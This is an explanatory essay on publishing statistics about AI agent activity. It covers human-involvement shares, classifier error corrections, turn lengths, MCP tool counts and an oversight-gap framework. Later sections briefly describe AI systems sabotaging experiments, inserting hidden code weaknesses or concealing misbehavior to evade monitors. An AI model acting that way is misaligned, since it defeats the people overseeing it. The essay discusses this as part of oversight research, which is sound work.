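# Public Statistics on AI Agent Activity: The Case for Using Them in Policy, and the Objections

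## What agent activity statistics are and who has asked for them

Agent activity statistics are aggregate figures on what AI agents do: how many actions they take, how long they run and how closely people supervise them. For example, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sampled 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on Claude and estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of them. That figure is an upper bound, because the automatic classification sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

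Anthropic's figure covers one company's customers over a few months. Some researchers and institutions want similar figures for a whole society, at regular intervals. They argue that governments could then notice early if human oversight was weakening, and would have better evidence than anecdotes for labor, liability and safety policy.

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code, sending messages or making purchases. Image classifiers and chatbots that only answer questions are not agents. Each use of a tool is a tool call, which is usually the smallest unit of activity counted. A single request to book a trip may lead to dozens of tool calls as the agent searches for flights, reads a calendar, fills in a form and pays.

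Researchers define "agent" differently, so their totals differ and can't sensibly be added together. Anthropic includes any AI system with tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, included only systems that could reliably make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, and left out products that only write code. Leaving those out could change a total considerably, since software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample.

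Autonomy is the extent to which an agent works without a person's involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and, at the highest level, observer. The paper distinguishes autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to act. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day in the background unsupervised.

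Human oversight means approving an agent's steps beforehand, watching and interrupting it, or reviewing its results, in order to keep it within bounds. The human involvement share is the percentage of agent actions in which a person appears to do any of these things. Anthropic's 73% is an example. Some products have an auto-approve setting, which lets the agent act without asking permission for each step. Some work needs little oversight, so a low share is not bad in itself. The worry is an oversight gap, the difference between the oversight an activity needs and the oversight it gets.

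Laboratory tests cannot settle how autonomous a model will be, because autonomy also depends on how the model is deployed. Staufer and colleagues describe an employee who closely directs the work while setting up an agent in Breeze, an agent builder from the business software company HubSpot. Once the agent is finished, a change in a database can trigger it, and it may then run in the background without anyone's approval. The underlying model need not change between the two stages. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that tests before release miss what customers do later, when they retrain a model, connect it to new tools or wrap it in software that helps it pursue longer goals. Finding out how autonomous agents are therefore requires measuring them in use.

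### Counts of agents, of supervision and of incidents

A statistical office could publish counts of agents, measures of supervision or counts of incidents, and different parties hold the records for each.

The deployer, which is Chan and colleagues' term for the firm that runs an agent and serves it to users, is best placed to count agents. It can see everything that goes into the agent and comes out. A company whose tool the agent uses, such as a bank or booking site, sees only the requests that reach it. A cloud provider may notice a very large deployment from the computing power it uses. A developer that sells access to its model may be unable to count agents at all. For example, Anthropic counted tool calls instead because it has no reliable way to link separate customer requests into one agent's session.

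Some agents are missing from every count. An agent can start other agents to do parts of its task, and Chan and colleagues knew of no way to tell when one had. People can also download a model and run an agent on their own machine, with no deployer in between. Websites could help count agents if the agents identified themselves, but few do so in a way that a site can verify. Staufer and colleagues found that 7 of the 30 products they studied publish stable identifying details for their web traffic, while 6 imitate an ordinary Chrome browser.

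Measuring supervision requires more detailed records of who approved an action, who interrupted the agent, and who read the output afterwards. A company that owns both the model and the product holds most of these records. Anthropic, for example, can follow a whole session in Claude Code, its own coding agent. For agents that its customers build, it sees only individual tool calls and the text around them, so it has no record if a customer's employee checks the work an hour later. Sometimes nobody keeps the record, because some providers offer business customers access to language models without logging inputs or outputs, as Chan and colleagues point out.

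Victims, deployers, banks and security researchers each know of some incidents, but no single party has the full set. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for 8 of the 30 products. Even a complete list would be hard to interpret without the exposure, meaning the amount of activity in which incidents could have happened. Ten mistaken payments would be a rate of 1% among a thousand agent purchases, but one in a million among ten million. Activity counts supply the denominator for such rates, which is one of the better reasons for wanting them.

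### Where the proposal came from

Calls for public measurement predate current AI agents. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, urged governments to measure AI systems continuously, as they already did with inflation and road traffic. They suggested pilot projects that included keeping a national record of harms and tracking adoption by sector through counts of deployed systems. They also hoped monitoring would give early warning of progress towards more autonomous systems and so prompt governments to develop new approaches to oversight.

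Whittlestone and Clark asked for less than the present proposal needs, though. A footnote limits governments to what an ordinary customer could learn about a commercial product. That would be enough to count products on the market, but not to measure how often anyone approves an agent's actions, since companies keep that in their own logs. Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments did not build this capacity, companies would fund measurement schemes that suited their commercial interests. The 73% figure comes from a developer's study of its own customers, which Clark, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote. This doesn't mean the figure is slanted, and the study gives reasons for reading it as an upper bound, but an outsider cannot repeat the count without the logs.

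In June 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They asked developers to report how often each kind of harmful content occurs, how they detect it and what they do about it, as social media platforms already did. They argued that policymakers should require the reports if companies would not publish them voluntarily. They answered the objection about cost by saying that a company can estimate these frequencies from a small sample of interactions.

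A modest random sample of agent activity is enough to measure human supervision, but it measures rare harm poorly. In a random sample of 10,000 tool calls, a human involvement share of 73% has a margin of error of less than one percentage point. An accident that happens once in 10,000 calls would appear in such a sample about once on average, and more than a third of samples would miss it completely.

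A year after Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about text and images, Chan and colleagues wrote about agents and asked for "visibility", meaning information about who uses agents and where, why and how they use them. To provide it, deployers could attach identifiers to an agent's outputs, and both deployers and tool providers could monitor activity in real time and keep logs of it. Chan and colleagues suggest that summary statistics from the identifiers could inform governments and the public about how much agents are used in high-risk settings.

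Chan and colleagues argue for aggregates because some harms are nearly invisible case by case. If a company gives an agent the ongoing task of finding, interviewing and hiring staff, a bias in its choices might take years to show, and the worst consequences might be apparent only to someone who looked at how companies in general use agents for hiring. Chan and colleagues weigh this against the risk of surveillance, since records about agents that run people's errands are close to being records about the people. They would therefore give each party the least detailed access that serves its purpose, and aggregates reveal less about individuals than any other form of access they discuss. They do not recommend immediate adoption, and they call for more research on how to limit the harm these measures could do.

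Institutions then took up the idea. The same three methods appear in the *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. In September 2025, the nonprofit Partnership on AI published *Preparing for AI Agent Governance*, which advised policymakers to gather evidence about agents before writing prescriptive rules. In other recommendations, the group supports pilots of agent monitoring across sectors, with the privacy questions about data flows resolved.

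The closest match to a society-wide statistic is the "agentic census" that Ayush Chopra, a doctoral candidate at MIT, proposed in *The Invisible Economy* in June 2025. He draws on the example of the United States census, which guides $2.8 trillion of federal spending a year. He wants public infrastructure that would identify agents, catalogue what they can do and monitor how they affect human skills. Researchers would use the results to simulate the whole workforce, people and agents together, and see disruptions before they arrive. He argues that ordinary statistics measure outcomes only after they happen, and that if no public body collects the data, only the companies that build agents will have it. He thought there were perhaps two or three years to build the system.

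Chopra's working demonstration does not yet count the agents at work, as a census would have to. It estimates what agents could do, for example that automation could affect 116,000 workers and $12.8 billion of economic activity in North Carolina. His description also includes no measure of supervision, so ten thousand agents that wait for approval at every step would look the same in it as ten thousand that nobody watches.

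*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* followed in July 2026 with far wider backing. Casper and Mindermann (2026) were the lead writers for more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They write that agents now interact and act together on the web, and that humans know little about what these agents do. The section on ecosystem monitoring, which means tracking AI systems and their effects across society, describes usage data as an important way to learn how AI affects the world. It also lists the difficulties of protecting privacy, sharing what companies learn, and using the data to understand AI's impacts. They acknowledge that hostile users can evade most of the methods.

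Casper and Mindermann describe their document as a consensus on research priorities, not policy, so it does not endorse published national figures. In its conclusion, they ask policymakers to set up reporting infrastructure that would collect evidence from the leading developers. Elsewhere they recommend shared incident reporting, similar to the way aircraft manufacturers pool accident data. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles. That list omits everyday activity, so a regulator would know how many accidents had happened but not out of how many actions.

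### What developers disclose now

Developers need to be pressed for information because they don't already publish most of what matters. Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields for each of their 30 agents, using public documents and correspondence with the companies. Eight of those fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact, and the researchers found nothing public for 135 of the resulting 240 entries (56%). Agents for business workflows had the most gaps, at 66%, and chat products had the fewest, at 44%.

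Companies disclose more about how to stop their agents than about safety testing. Twenty of the 30 products have a documented way to pause or stop the agent, and half refer to some general safety framework. Nine report the agent's results on capability tests. But 25 disclose no internal safety results, 23 have no information on outside testing, and only 4 have a safety document about the agent itself rather than the underlying model. When Staufer and colleagues offered the companies four weeks to correct the entries, 4 of the 30 gave substantive comments. They conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed.

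The Index records documentation, and its compilers ran no experiments on the agents, so it cannot show how much anyone supervises them. It does show that 10 of the 30 products let users see a detailed trace of the agent's actions. A company could add up such traces to produce a public statistic, but it would have to be willing or legally required to do so.

### The argument and three objections

The case for publication is that usage logs can be turned into figures, from which policymakers can draw inferences and make decisions. Suppose that agents pay invoices for thousands of firms. The developer's systems automatically log each payment as a tool call in usage records known as provider telemetry. An analyst publishes the share of payments in which a person appeared to be involved, which falls from 73% one year to 65% the next. A financial regulator infers that firms are watching their payments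 less and decides to require a human signature for payments above a certain sum.

Coarse statistics can mislead a regulator. The human involvement share might have fallen because many small, harmless payments joined the total, or it might have held steady while a few firms let agents move large sums unattended. Delay is also a problem, because the agents in use when the rule takes effect may work quite differently from those in the logs. Symbolic compliance, which means meeting the form of a rule without changing the conduct it was meant to change, makes the data itself unreliable. A firm can raise its human involvement share by adding an approval button that staff press without reading, even though nobody supervises any more than before.

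Only the objection that the statistics are too coarse comes from the study of agents. Anthropic warns that its own reassuring averages can obscure the riskiest deployments. Delay is an old complaint about economic statistics. Chopra makes it against official figures when arguing for his census, but a census that took a year to compile would be open to the same complaint. The objection about symbolic compliance comes from research on how organizations respond to regulation, particularly employment law. Staufer and colleagues see something similar in agent documentation, where companies publish broad safety principles but disclose the evidence selectively, and they call it a weaker form of "safety-washing". They studied product documents, so applying their finding to activity figures is an analogy.

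The closest thing to criticism comes mostly from supporters with reservations. Whittlestone and Clark feared that a government might set up a measurement body with too little connection to the people making decisions. Anthropic favors more monitoring after release but thinks it is too early to mandate particular forms of supervision, such as human approval of every action. On that view, the regulator in the example could be right that the share had fallen and still choose the wrong remedy.

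## How agent logs become a published figure

A payment by an invoice agent built on Claude enters Anthropic's records as a few lines of text. The company that runs the agent sends Claude its instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools. Claude replies with the name of a tool and the details to enter in it, such as a payee and an amount. The company's software then makes the payment and sends back a result. Anthropic's log therefore contains the request and whatever the software sent back, but nothing from the bank. Anthropic cannot tell whether the trades in its logs went through, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts are security tests.

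### Recording and classifying the calls

Anthropic turned records like these into percentages in its study of February 2026. The 998,481 tool calls are a random sample from its public API, the interface through which thousands of customers' programs reach its models. Because the study sampled calls, agents that make more calls count for more. If a coding agent makes 200 calls to fix a bug and a booking agent makes 5 to reserve a table, the coding agent will have forty times as many calls in the sample, though each did one job for one person. So the 73% figure for human involvement is a share of tool calls, and the share of agents or jobs with a person involved could be quite different.

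The logs don't record whether a person was supervising a call, so that has to be inferred. A million calls is too many for staff to read, and Anthropic's privacy constraints prevented manual inspection, so the company had Claude label each call from its context, including the customer's instructions and the conversation up to that point. The labels covered whether a person appeared to be involved, what safeguards the agent had, whether the action was reversible, how complex the goal was and which field of work it belonged to. Claude could also label something "not inferable".

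Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Anthropic set no rigid criteria for the levels and relied on the model's general judgment, so the scores are useful only for comparing kinds of action. Even those comparisons can look odd. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading for profit had an average risk score of 2.2, while responding to fire emergencies and giving out fire safety information averaged 3.6.

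The share of agent calls with human involvement depends on the definition of involvement. If a person looks over an agent's work after every tenth call, a count of individually approved calls would give 10%, but a count of calls made under someone's direction would give 100%. Anthropic's wording, a human in the loop "in some way", is closer to the broader count. A regulator who wanted to know how many payments someone had signed off would need the count of individual approvals. Even that would not show how carefully anyone looked, since users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic.

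### Grouping the calls and applying the minimum

Anthropic groups similar records with a privacy tool originally named Clio and, as of 2026, called Anthropic Insights. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from this kind of tool, describes how Clio handles ordinary chats. A model first writes short notes on each conversation, leaving out personal details. The software then clusters conversations with similar notes and drops the clusters that are too small. A second model summarizes each remaining cluster from a random sample of its notes, with some notes from other clusters for contrast. Finally, a model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, where 1 means that the summary contains direct identifiers such as names.

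The aggregation minimum is the rule that drops small clusters. *CLIOPATRA* gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of too small. The original paper, *Clio* (2024), describes minimums for both conversations and separate accounts. Without the account minimum, a cluster containing only 40,000 calls from one hospital chain's agent would easily pass a minimum for calls, even though it would describe a single hospital chain.

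In the February study, Anthropic likewise left out clusters with too few distinct tool calls or too few customers. Tasks that only a few customers perform therefore don't appear, and these may include some of the rare cases that matter most for safety. A total such as 73% doesn't need this protection because it covers nearly a million calls, but finer breakdowns do. If the minimum is 20 customers and 400 customers are spread evenly over ten industries, each industry has 40 and can be published. If each industry is then split evenly across five regions, each group has only 8 and none can be published.

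The minimum does not guarantee privacy either. Clio produces written descriptions, which makes it difficult to apply formal guarantees such as differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output. Its designers instead tested its privacy layers on sample conversations. A statistical office that published only percentages could apply formal guarantees more easily.

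### What Anthropic reported in February 2026

Anthropic also reported that 0.8% of the calls in its sample, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Humans were involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic offers two likely reasons for the difference. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give the agent more freedom.

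Another of the headline figures, 80%, is harder to interpret because Anthropic describes it in two ways. In the main text, it is the share of calls from agents that appear to have at least one kind of safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A footnote to the same sentence calls it an upper bound on calls "with direct human oversight". These claims differ because an agent that can read files but not delete them has a safeguard even if nobody is watching it. The main text is more plausible. Calls under direct human oversight should all be among the 73% that have a person involved in some way, so their share can't be as high as 80%. Anyone who quotes the 80% should therefore present it as the share with some safeguard, not as a measure of human supervision.

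Anthropic's other source, Claude Code, shows whole sessions rather than single calls, but it is one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software engineering. The main measure is turn length, the time from when Claude starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the months of the study.

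The longest turns changed much more. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed relatively stable, so the claim that Claude Code works on its own for longer is true only of a small fraction of turns.

Anthropic notes that the rise was smooth across model releases. If more capable models were the only cause, the length should have jumped at each release. Anthropic suggests that trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also played a part.

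The longest turns have become somewhat shorter since mid-January. Anthropic suggests this is partly because the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people returned from the holidays and replaced hobby projects with more tightly defined work. Both explanations involve a change in the mix of users or tasks, so neither requires any individual user to have become more cautious.

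Turn length also depends on how often the agent stops on its own. Claude Code stops to ask a question more than twice as often in the hardest tasks as in the simplest, and in hard tasks it stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. The most common reason, accounting for 35% of these stops, is to offer the user a choice between approaches. If a developer trained its model to ask fewer questions, turns would get longer even if users behaved as before.

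Anthropic also compared users by experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions use full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share passes 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced ones. Anthropic takes this to mean that people shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. If so, greater use of auto-approve may not mean weaker oversight.

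The data covers accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Part of the difference may be that people who use the tool this heavily were more willing to use auto-approve from the start. Anthropic adds that manual approval is the default, so some new users may not have changed the setting yet.

### Correcting for false labels

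The 73% is an upper bound because Claude, which classified the calls, mostly erred by labeling calls as having human involvement when they had none. When Anthropic checked the labels, Claude was nearly always right that a call had no human involvement. Its labels of human involvement were less reliable because many transcripts contain text from a person who isn't directing the agent. For example, an agent that moderates a forum reads users' posts, but those users aren't supervising it.

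A simple formula corrects for this if the size of the error is known. Let *t* be the true share of calls with a person involved, and let *f* be the rate at which the classifier labels unsupervised calls as supervised. Assume that it never misses a person who is really there, which is close to what Anthropic found. The reported share *p* then consists of all the supervised calls plus a fraction *f* of the others:

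p = t + f(1 − t)

Solving for the true share gives:

t = (p − f) / (1 − f)

Anthropic's article gives the direction of the error but not its rate, so the values of *f* below are illustrative. The reported share is 73% throughout.

| False-label rate (f), illustrative | True involvement share | Part of the "supervised" calls that nobody supervised |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 0% |
| 10% | 70% | 4% |
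| 20% | 66% | 9% |
| 30% | 61% | 16% |

These corrections are far larger than the sampling error. With 998,481 randomly chosen calls, chance alone would move the 73% by less than a tenth of a percentage point in either direction, while a false-label rate of 30% would move it by about 12 points. Adding another million calls would not reduce the error from false labels.

The correction covers only the involvement that the classifier could detect. It leaves out later checks by a customer's staff, so the share of calls that somebody eventually checks could be higher than 73%.

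For a regular statistic, a changing error rate is a bigger problem than a high one. Suppose that in the first year the true share is 70% and *f* is 10%, so the published figure is 73%. In the second year the true share falls to 61%, but *f* rises to 30%, so the published figure is again 73%. Unsupervised calls have grown from 30% to 39% of the total, but a regulator reading the statistic sees no change.

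This could happen even if nobody changes the classifier. If agents spread from coding into customer service and moderation, more transcripts would contain messages from people who aren't supervising anything, and *f* would probably rise. Replacing the labeling model could raise or lower *f*.

A constant error rate does less damage, but it makes real changes look smaller. Suppose the financial regulator sees the involvement share for invoice payments fall from 73% to 65%. If *f* is 30% in both years, the true share has fallen from 61% to 50%, a drop of 11 points rather than 8.

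The remedy is to measure *f* for each edition and publish it. If staff took 400 calls that they knew were unsupervised and found that the classifier had mislabeled 30%, they could place the true share between roughly 59% and 64%. Such calls are hard to get. Anthropic validated its labels against internal data where it could, because it can't read its customers' records, and the error rate for its own employees' agents may differ from the rate for a bank's or a retailer's. A statistical office would need some customers to volunteer records for checking.

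### Later releases

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) is the closest thing to a later edition of the February study. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, a period that overlaps with the earlier study and extends past it, but it uses different measures. People made about 70% of the planning decisions in a session, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each user message set off around 10 actions by Claude on average, and sometimes more than 100.

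The June measures are informative, but they don't continue the February series, so they can't show whether the longest turns kept getting shorter or whether auto-approve became more common. Economists can compare this month's unemployment rate with last month's because the statistical office asks the same questions each time. A public series on agents would also need to use the same measures in each release.

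The June researchers improved the checking by comparing the classifier's labels with Claude Code's automatic records of whether a session added or deleted lines of code. More than 90% of the sessions labeled as creating or modifying code had recorded code changes. No such record exists for who made a decision, so the 70% and 20% figures still depend heavily on the model's reading of the transcript.

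Anthropic also left non-interactive use out of the June figures, although it makes up a substantial share of activity. In non-interactive use, a script or scheduled job, rather than a person, starts the agent. The February figures on turns and auto-approve also cover only interactive sessions. Both releases on Claude Code therefore omit the use that a person is least likely to be watching, and Anthropic says that finding a way to measure it is a priority.

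Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers three measurements, one of which is how well people can oversee the company's own agents and intervene. According to BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. That month it blocked more than 20,000 of over a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews activity afterwards, and about 50 high-priority cases a week reach human reviewers.

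These numbers can't be compared with the 73%. All actions on the internal platform passed through a monitor, but the monitor is software, so a human involvement share would not include it. A company could report full monitoring coverage and a very low human involvement share for the same agents in the same month.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), released in October, uses yet another unit. It reports that by August the hours worked by interactive agents outnumbered employees' hours 6 to 1. One person can run several agents at the same time, so the ratio measures how much agent work there is per employee but not how much of it anyone watched.

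Anthropic has also begun to let outsiders use its data. In spring 2026, three research groups designed their own studies of Claude usage and ran them through Anthropic's own tool, Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) names the groups, which came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. This partly answers the complaint that only the developer can do the counting, but an error in how the tool labels or groups conversations could still carry over into the results.

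### Measures from outside the companies

Other companies' usage data is less informative about what agents do. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, reviewed studies of Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Perplexity's Comet, an agent that works in a web browser, alongside Anthropic's earlier ones. The studies show what kinds of work people bring to these systems, but Stein found little evidence on how often agents change things rather than only look up information. On supervision, he cites a survey of people who deploy agents, which found that 68% restrict them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervenes. That figure is a share of deployers, so it can't be used to check a share of calls.

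*AI Agent Autonomy* (jellyfishresearch) offers a closer comparison with Anthropic's turn lengths, using Claude Code records from customers of Jellyfish, an engineering-analytics software vendor. In data from spring 2026, the median turn was 1 minute and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes, about twice Anthropic's peak.

The two medians are closer than they look. Jellyfish counts in whole minutes and adds one, so a turn of 20 seconds becomes 1 minute. Its records also don't separate interactive from automated use, which may have added some very long runs. Some of the time is spent waiting, and one agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated software tests to finish.

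Jellyfish's data also suggests that a new model can make turn lengths jump, at least for a few weeks, although Anthropic found that they rose smoothly across model releases. When Claude Opus 4.7 came out, its 99.9th percentile turn length spiked above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90, within the previous model's range of 70 to 100 minutes. An annual figure taken during those weeks would misrepresent the trend.

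Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, used a method that needs no company logs. Many developers publish tools for agents in small programs that anyone can download. These programs are called MCP servers, after the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside software. Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 servers published between November 2024 and February 2026. He then used a Claude model to sort them into perception tools that read data, reasoning tools that analyze it, and action tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email.

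Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over those 16 months, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies. General-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer accounted for most of the change. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 labels and agreed with the model 81% of the time. Labeling mistakes at a steady rate would make a trend look smaller, as in the correction above, so they are unlikely to have produced the rise.

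The weak point is the download data, which Stein found for only 3,854 of the servers. A download records an installation, and a developer may install a tool, try it once and forget about it. Stein also counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server offers one tool for reading web pages and nine for clicking and typing, a single installation counts as nine uses of action tools, even if the agent only ever reads. Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect which tools developers are trying out.

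The 65% therefore doesn't mean that agents spend two-thirds of their time changing things. It also doesn't conflict with Anthropic's figure of 0.8% for irreversible actions, because Stein counts editing a file as an action, and file edits are usually easy to undo. His method can't measure supervision, because the same payment tool may require a manager's approval in one firm and run unattended in another.

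The method gives regulators quick, independent information. As part of a trial monitoring project with the UK's financial authorities, Stein found 47 servers that could execute payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. A regulator could have seen that growth without asking any company for its logs, and could then have asked specific firms how they supervise such payments.

The advantage may not last. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose, but one that controls a browser can be used for nearly anything, so its download count is weak evidence of what agents are doing. Agents may also start building their own tools as they need them instead of relying on public ones, and Stein expects his method to stop being useful if they do. The share of new servers with signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

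## Whether the figures show human oversight weakening

Supporters of public statistics on AI agents want them partly as an early warning that human oversight is weakening. This argument assumes that oversight can weaken gradually, with no single event to draw attention to it, that the weakening shows up in how people supervise agents before it causes serious harm, and that someone with the power to respond will notice and act. If any of these assumptions is false, the figures won't give an early warning, though they may still be useful, for example as denominators for incident rates.

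### Whether oversight erodes gradually

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. The position paper reviews earlier research and reports no new experiment. It builds on what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called the irony of automation. The more a machine does by itself, the less its operator practices, so the operator is least ready to step in when the machine fails.

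Someone who uses an agent has to pursue their own task while approving the agent's steps, judging whether they are correct and anticipating their consequences. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. During long sessions, people tire of approval requests and stop paying attention to what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue. With continued use, they may also lose the expertise needed to spot mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train models partly on human approval, so if tired people approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, later models may produce more of them.

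Their evidence for the long-term effect comes largely from studies of people who weren't supervising agents. They cite an observational study of doctors who may have lost skill at colonoscopy after using AI, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. In a more relevant study, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one company, and found that they took shortcuts such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that code was correct. But interviews at one point in time can't show whether the developers used to be more careful.

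Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a direct test of whether people pay attention to an agent's permission requests. While 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, the agent asked for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

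The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care. Each also saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people, and those who had already clicked through 50 requests may have been hasty reviewers from the start. Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product. Even so, a refusal rate below one in seven is hard to explain if most testers were reading the requests.

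Outside the laboratory, the evidence is self-reported. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then stopped caring because the requests were all similar. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong views about permissions may have been more likely to answer.

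Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that these effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for authorization while it is acting, and that agents are changing too fast for users to catch up. These points make adaptation look harder, but they don't show that people fail to adapt. Finding out would require testing the same people repeatedly over months, which none of these studies of agent users did.

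Oversight can also change in a single day. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, in which software rather than the user reviews the agent's actions, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. A quarterly statistic would show this change later than the company's own announcement, which came a week before the change took effect.

### The oversight gap

If oversight does erode, the published figure has to distinguish a harmful loss of supervision from a harmless one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for companies that use AI to do AI research. It defines oversight of that research as the extent to which people understand it and exercise informed control over it.

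Oversight demand is how much oversight the work needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, which includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. Achieved oversight is how much people actually provide, and it can fall short of capacity because a company wants to save money or is negligent. The oversight gap is demand minus achieved oversight:

G = D − A

Human approvals are at best a partial measure of A, and a published share of them contains no information about D. In the invoice example below, all the numbers are illustrative, and each row describes 1,000 payments.

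| Situation | Payments a person approves | Payments that need a check | Of those, properly checked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 730 | 400 | 340 | 60 |
| Approvals fall and demand falls | 650 | 300 | 280 | 20 |
| Approvals fall and demand is unchanged | 650 | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Approvals are steady and demand rises | 730 | 550 | 400 | 150 |

The regulator sees only the first column of numbers. The share falls from 73% to 65% in both the second and third rows, but the gap gets smaller in the second and larger in the third. In the fourth row the share is unchanged and the gap more than doubles, perhaps because firms started to let agents pay unfamiliar suppliers.

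The demand for oversight depends on how often agents make mistakes, how much work they produce and how much damage a mistake can do. More reliable agents need less checking, but faster ones produce more to check. The oversight a company achieves can also rise or fall. Automation may free researchers to spend more time on review, and agents leave logs that are easier to audit than human work. But automation may also leave a company with fewer researchers, who no longer know the code well enough to find errors in it.

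Chan and colleagues track changes in the demand for oversight rather than its absolute level, because people disagree about how much cost or delay is worth accepting for safety. A statistical office would face the same disagreement if it tried to publish the size of the gap.

### Four ways to measure it

Four of the framework's 14 metrics concern what AI systems decide, get wrong, try to undermine or have permission to do. One is a survey about high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a training run or release a model. After each decision, staff would report whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged, and what oversight they exercised. More AI involvement would suggest higher demand for oversight, and the answers about oversight would give some indication of how much was achieved. But the answers are subjective,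 and researchers may understate the role of AI to protect their reputations. The survey also doesn't measure whether the decisions were good.

Counting the defects that escape review comes closest to measuring the gap in oversight. A company would take random samples of AI-generated work, such as code changes or analyses of experiments, and record what kind of human review each item had, what defects it contained and whether anyone found them before the work went into use. If defects become more frequent while the level of review stays the same, demand for oversight has probably risen. Companies may disagree about what counts as a defect, especially in a scientific paper, and what they call "review" may range from a glance to a detailed audit.

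Chan and colleagues also warn that existing checks may catch human errors more reliably than AI errors. This is a serious problem for using defect rates as an early warning. A company that checks less carefully will also find fewer defects, so its reported rate could fall while the oversight gap widens.

The same difficulty affects counts of subversion incidents, in which an AI system tries to sabotage an experiment, insert a hidden weakness into code or conceal misbehavior. More incidents would indicate higher demand for oversight, even if the company stopped every one. But apparent sabotage can result from a misunderstood instruction, and a system trying to evade detection may succeed. A rise in the count could therefore mean worse behavior or better monitoring.

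Permission lists record what AI systems may do and what human approval each action requires. Companies already make these decisions, so the lists are fairly easy to compile. But they only show the rules, and practice may differ if managers grant exceptions freely or staff approve requests without thought. The lists also don't measure reliability. An agent allowed to change production code without review creates less demand for oversight if it makes fewer errors than the people it replaced.

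Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. If AI plays a larger part in high-stakes decisions while more of its work turns out to be defective, that is more worrying than either change alone. They acknowledge that many of the metrics show automation only after it has happened.

### From AI companies to society

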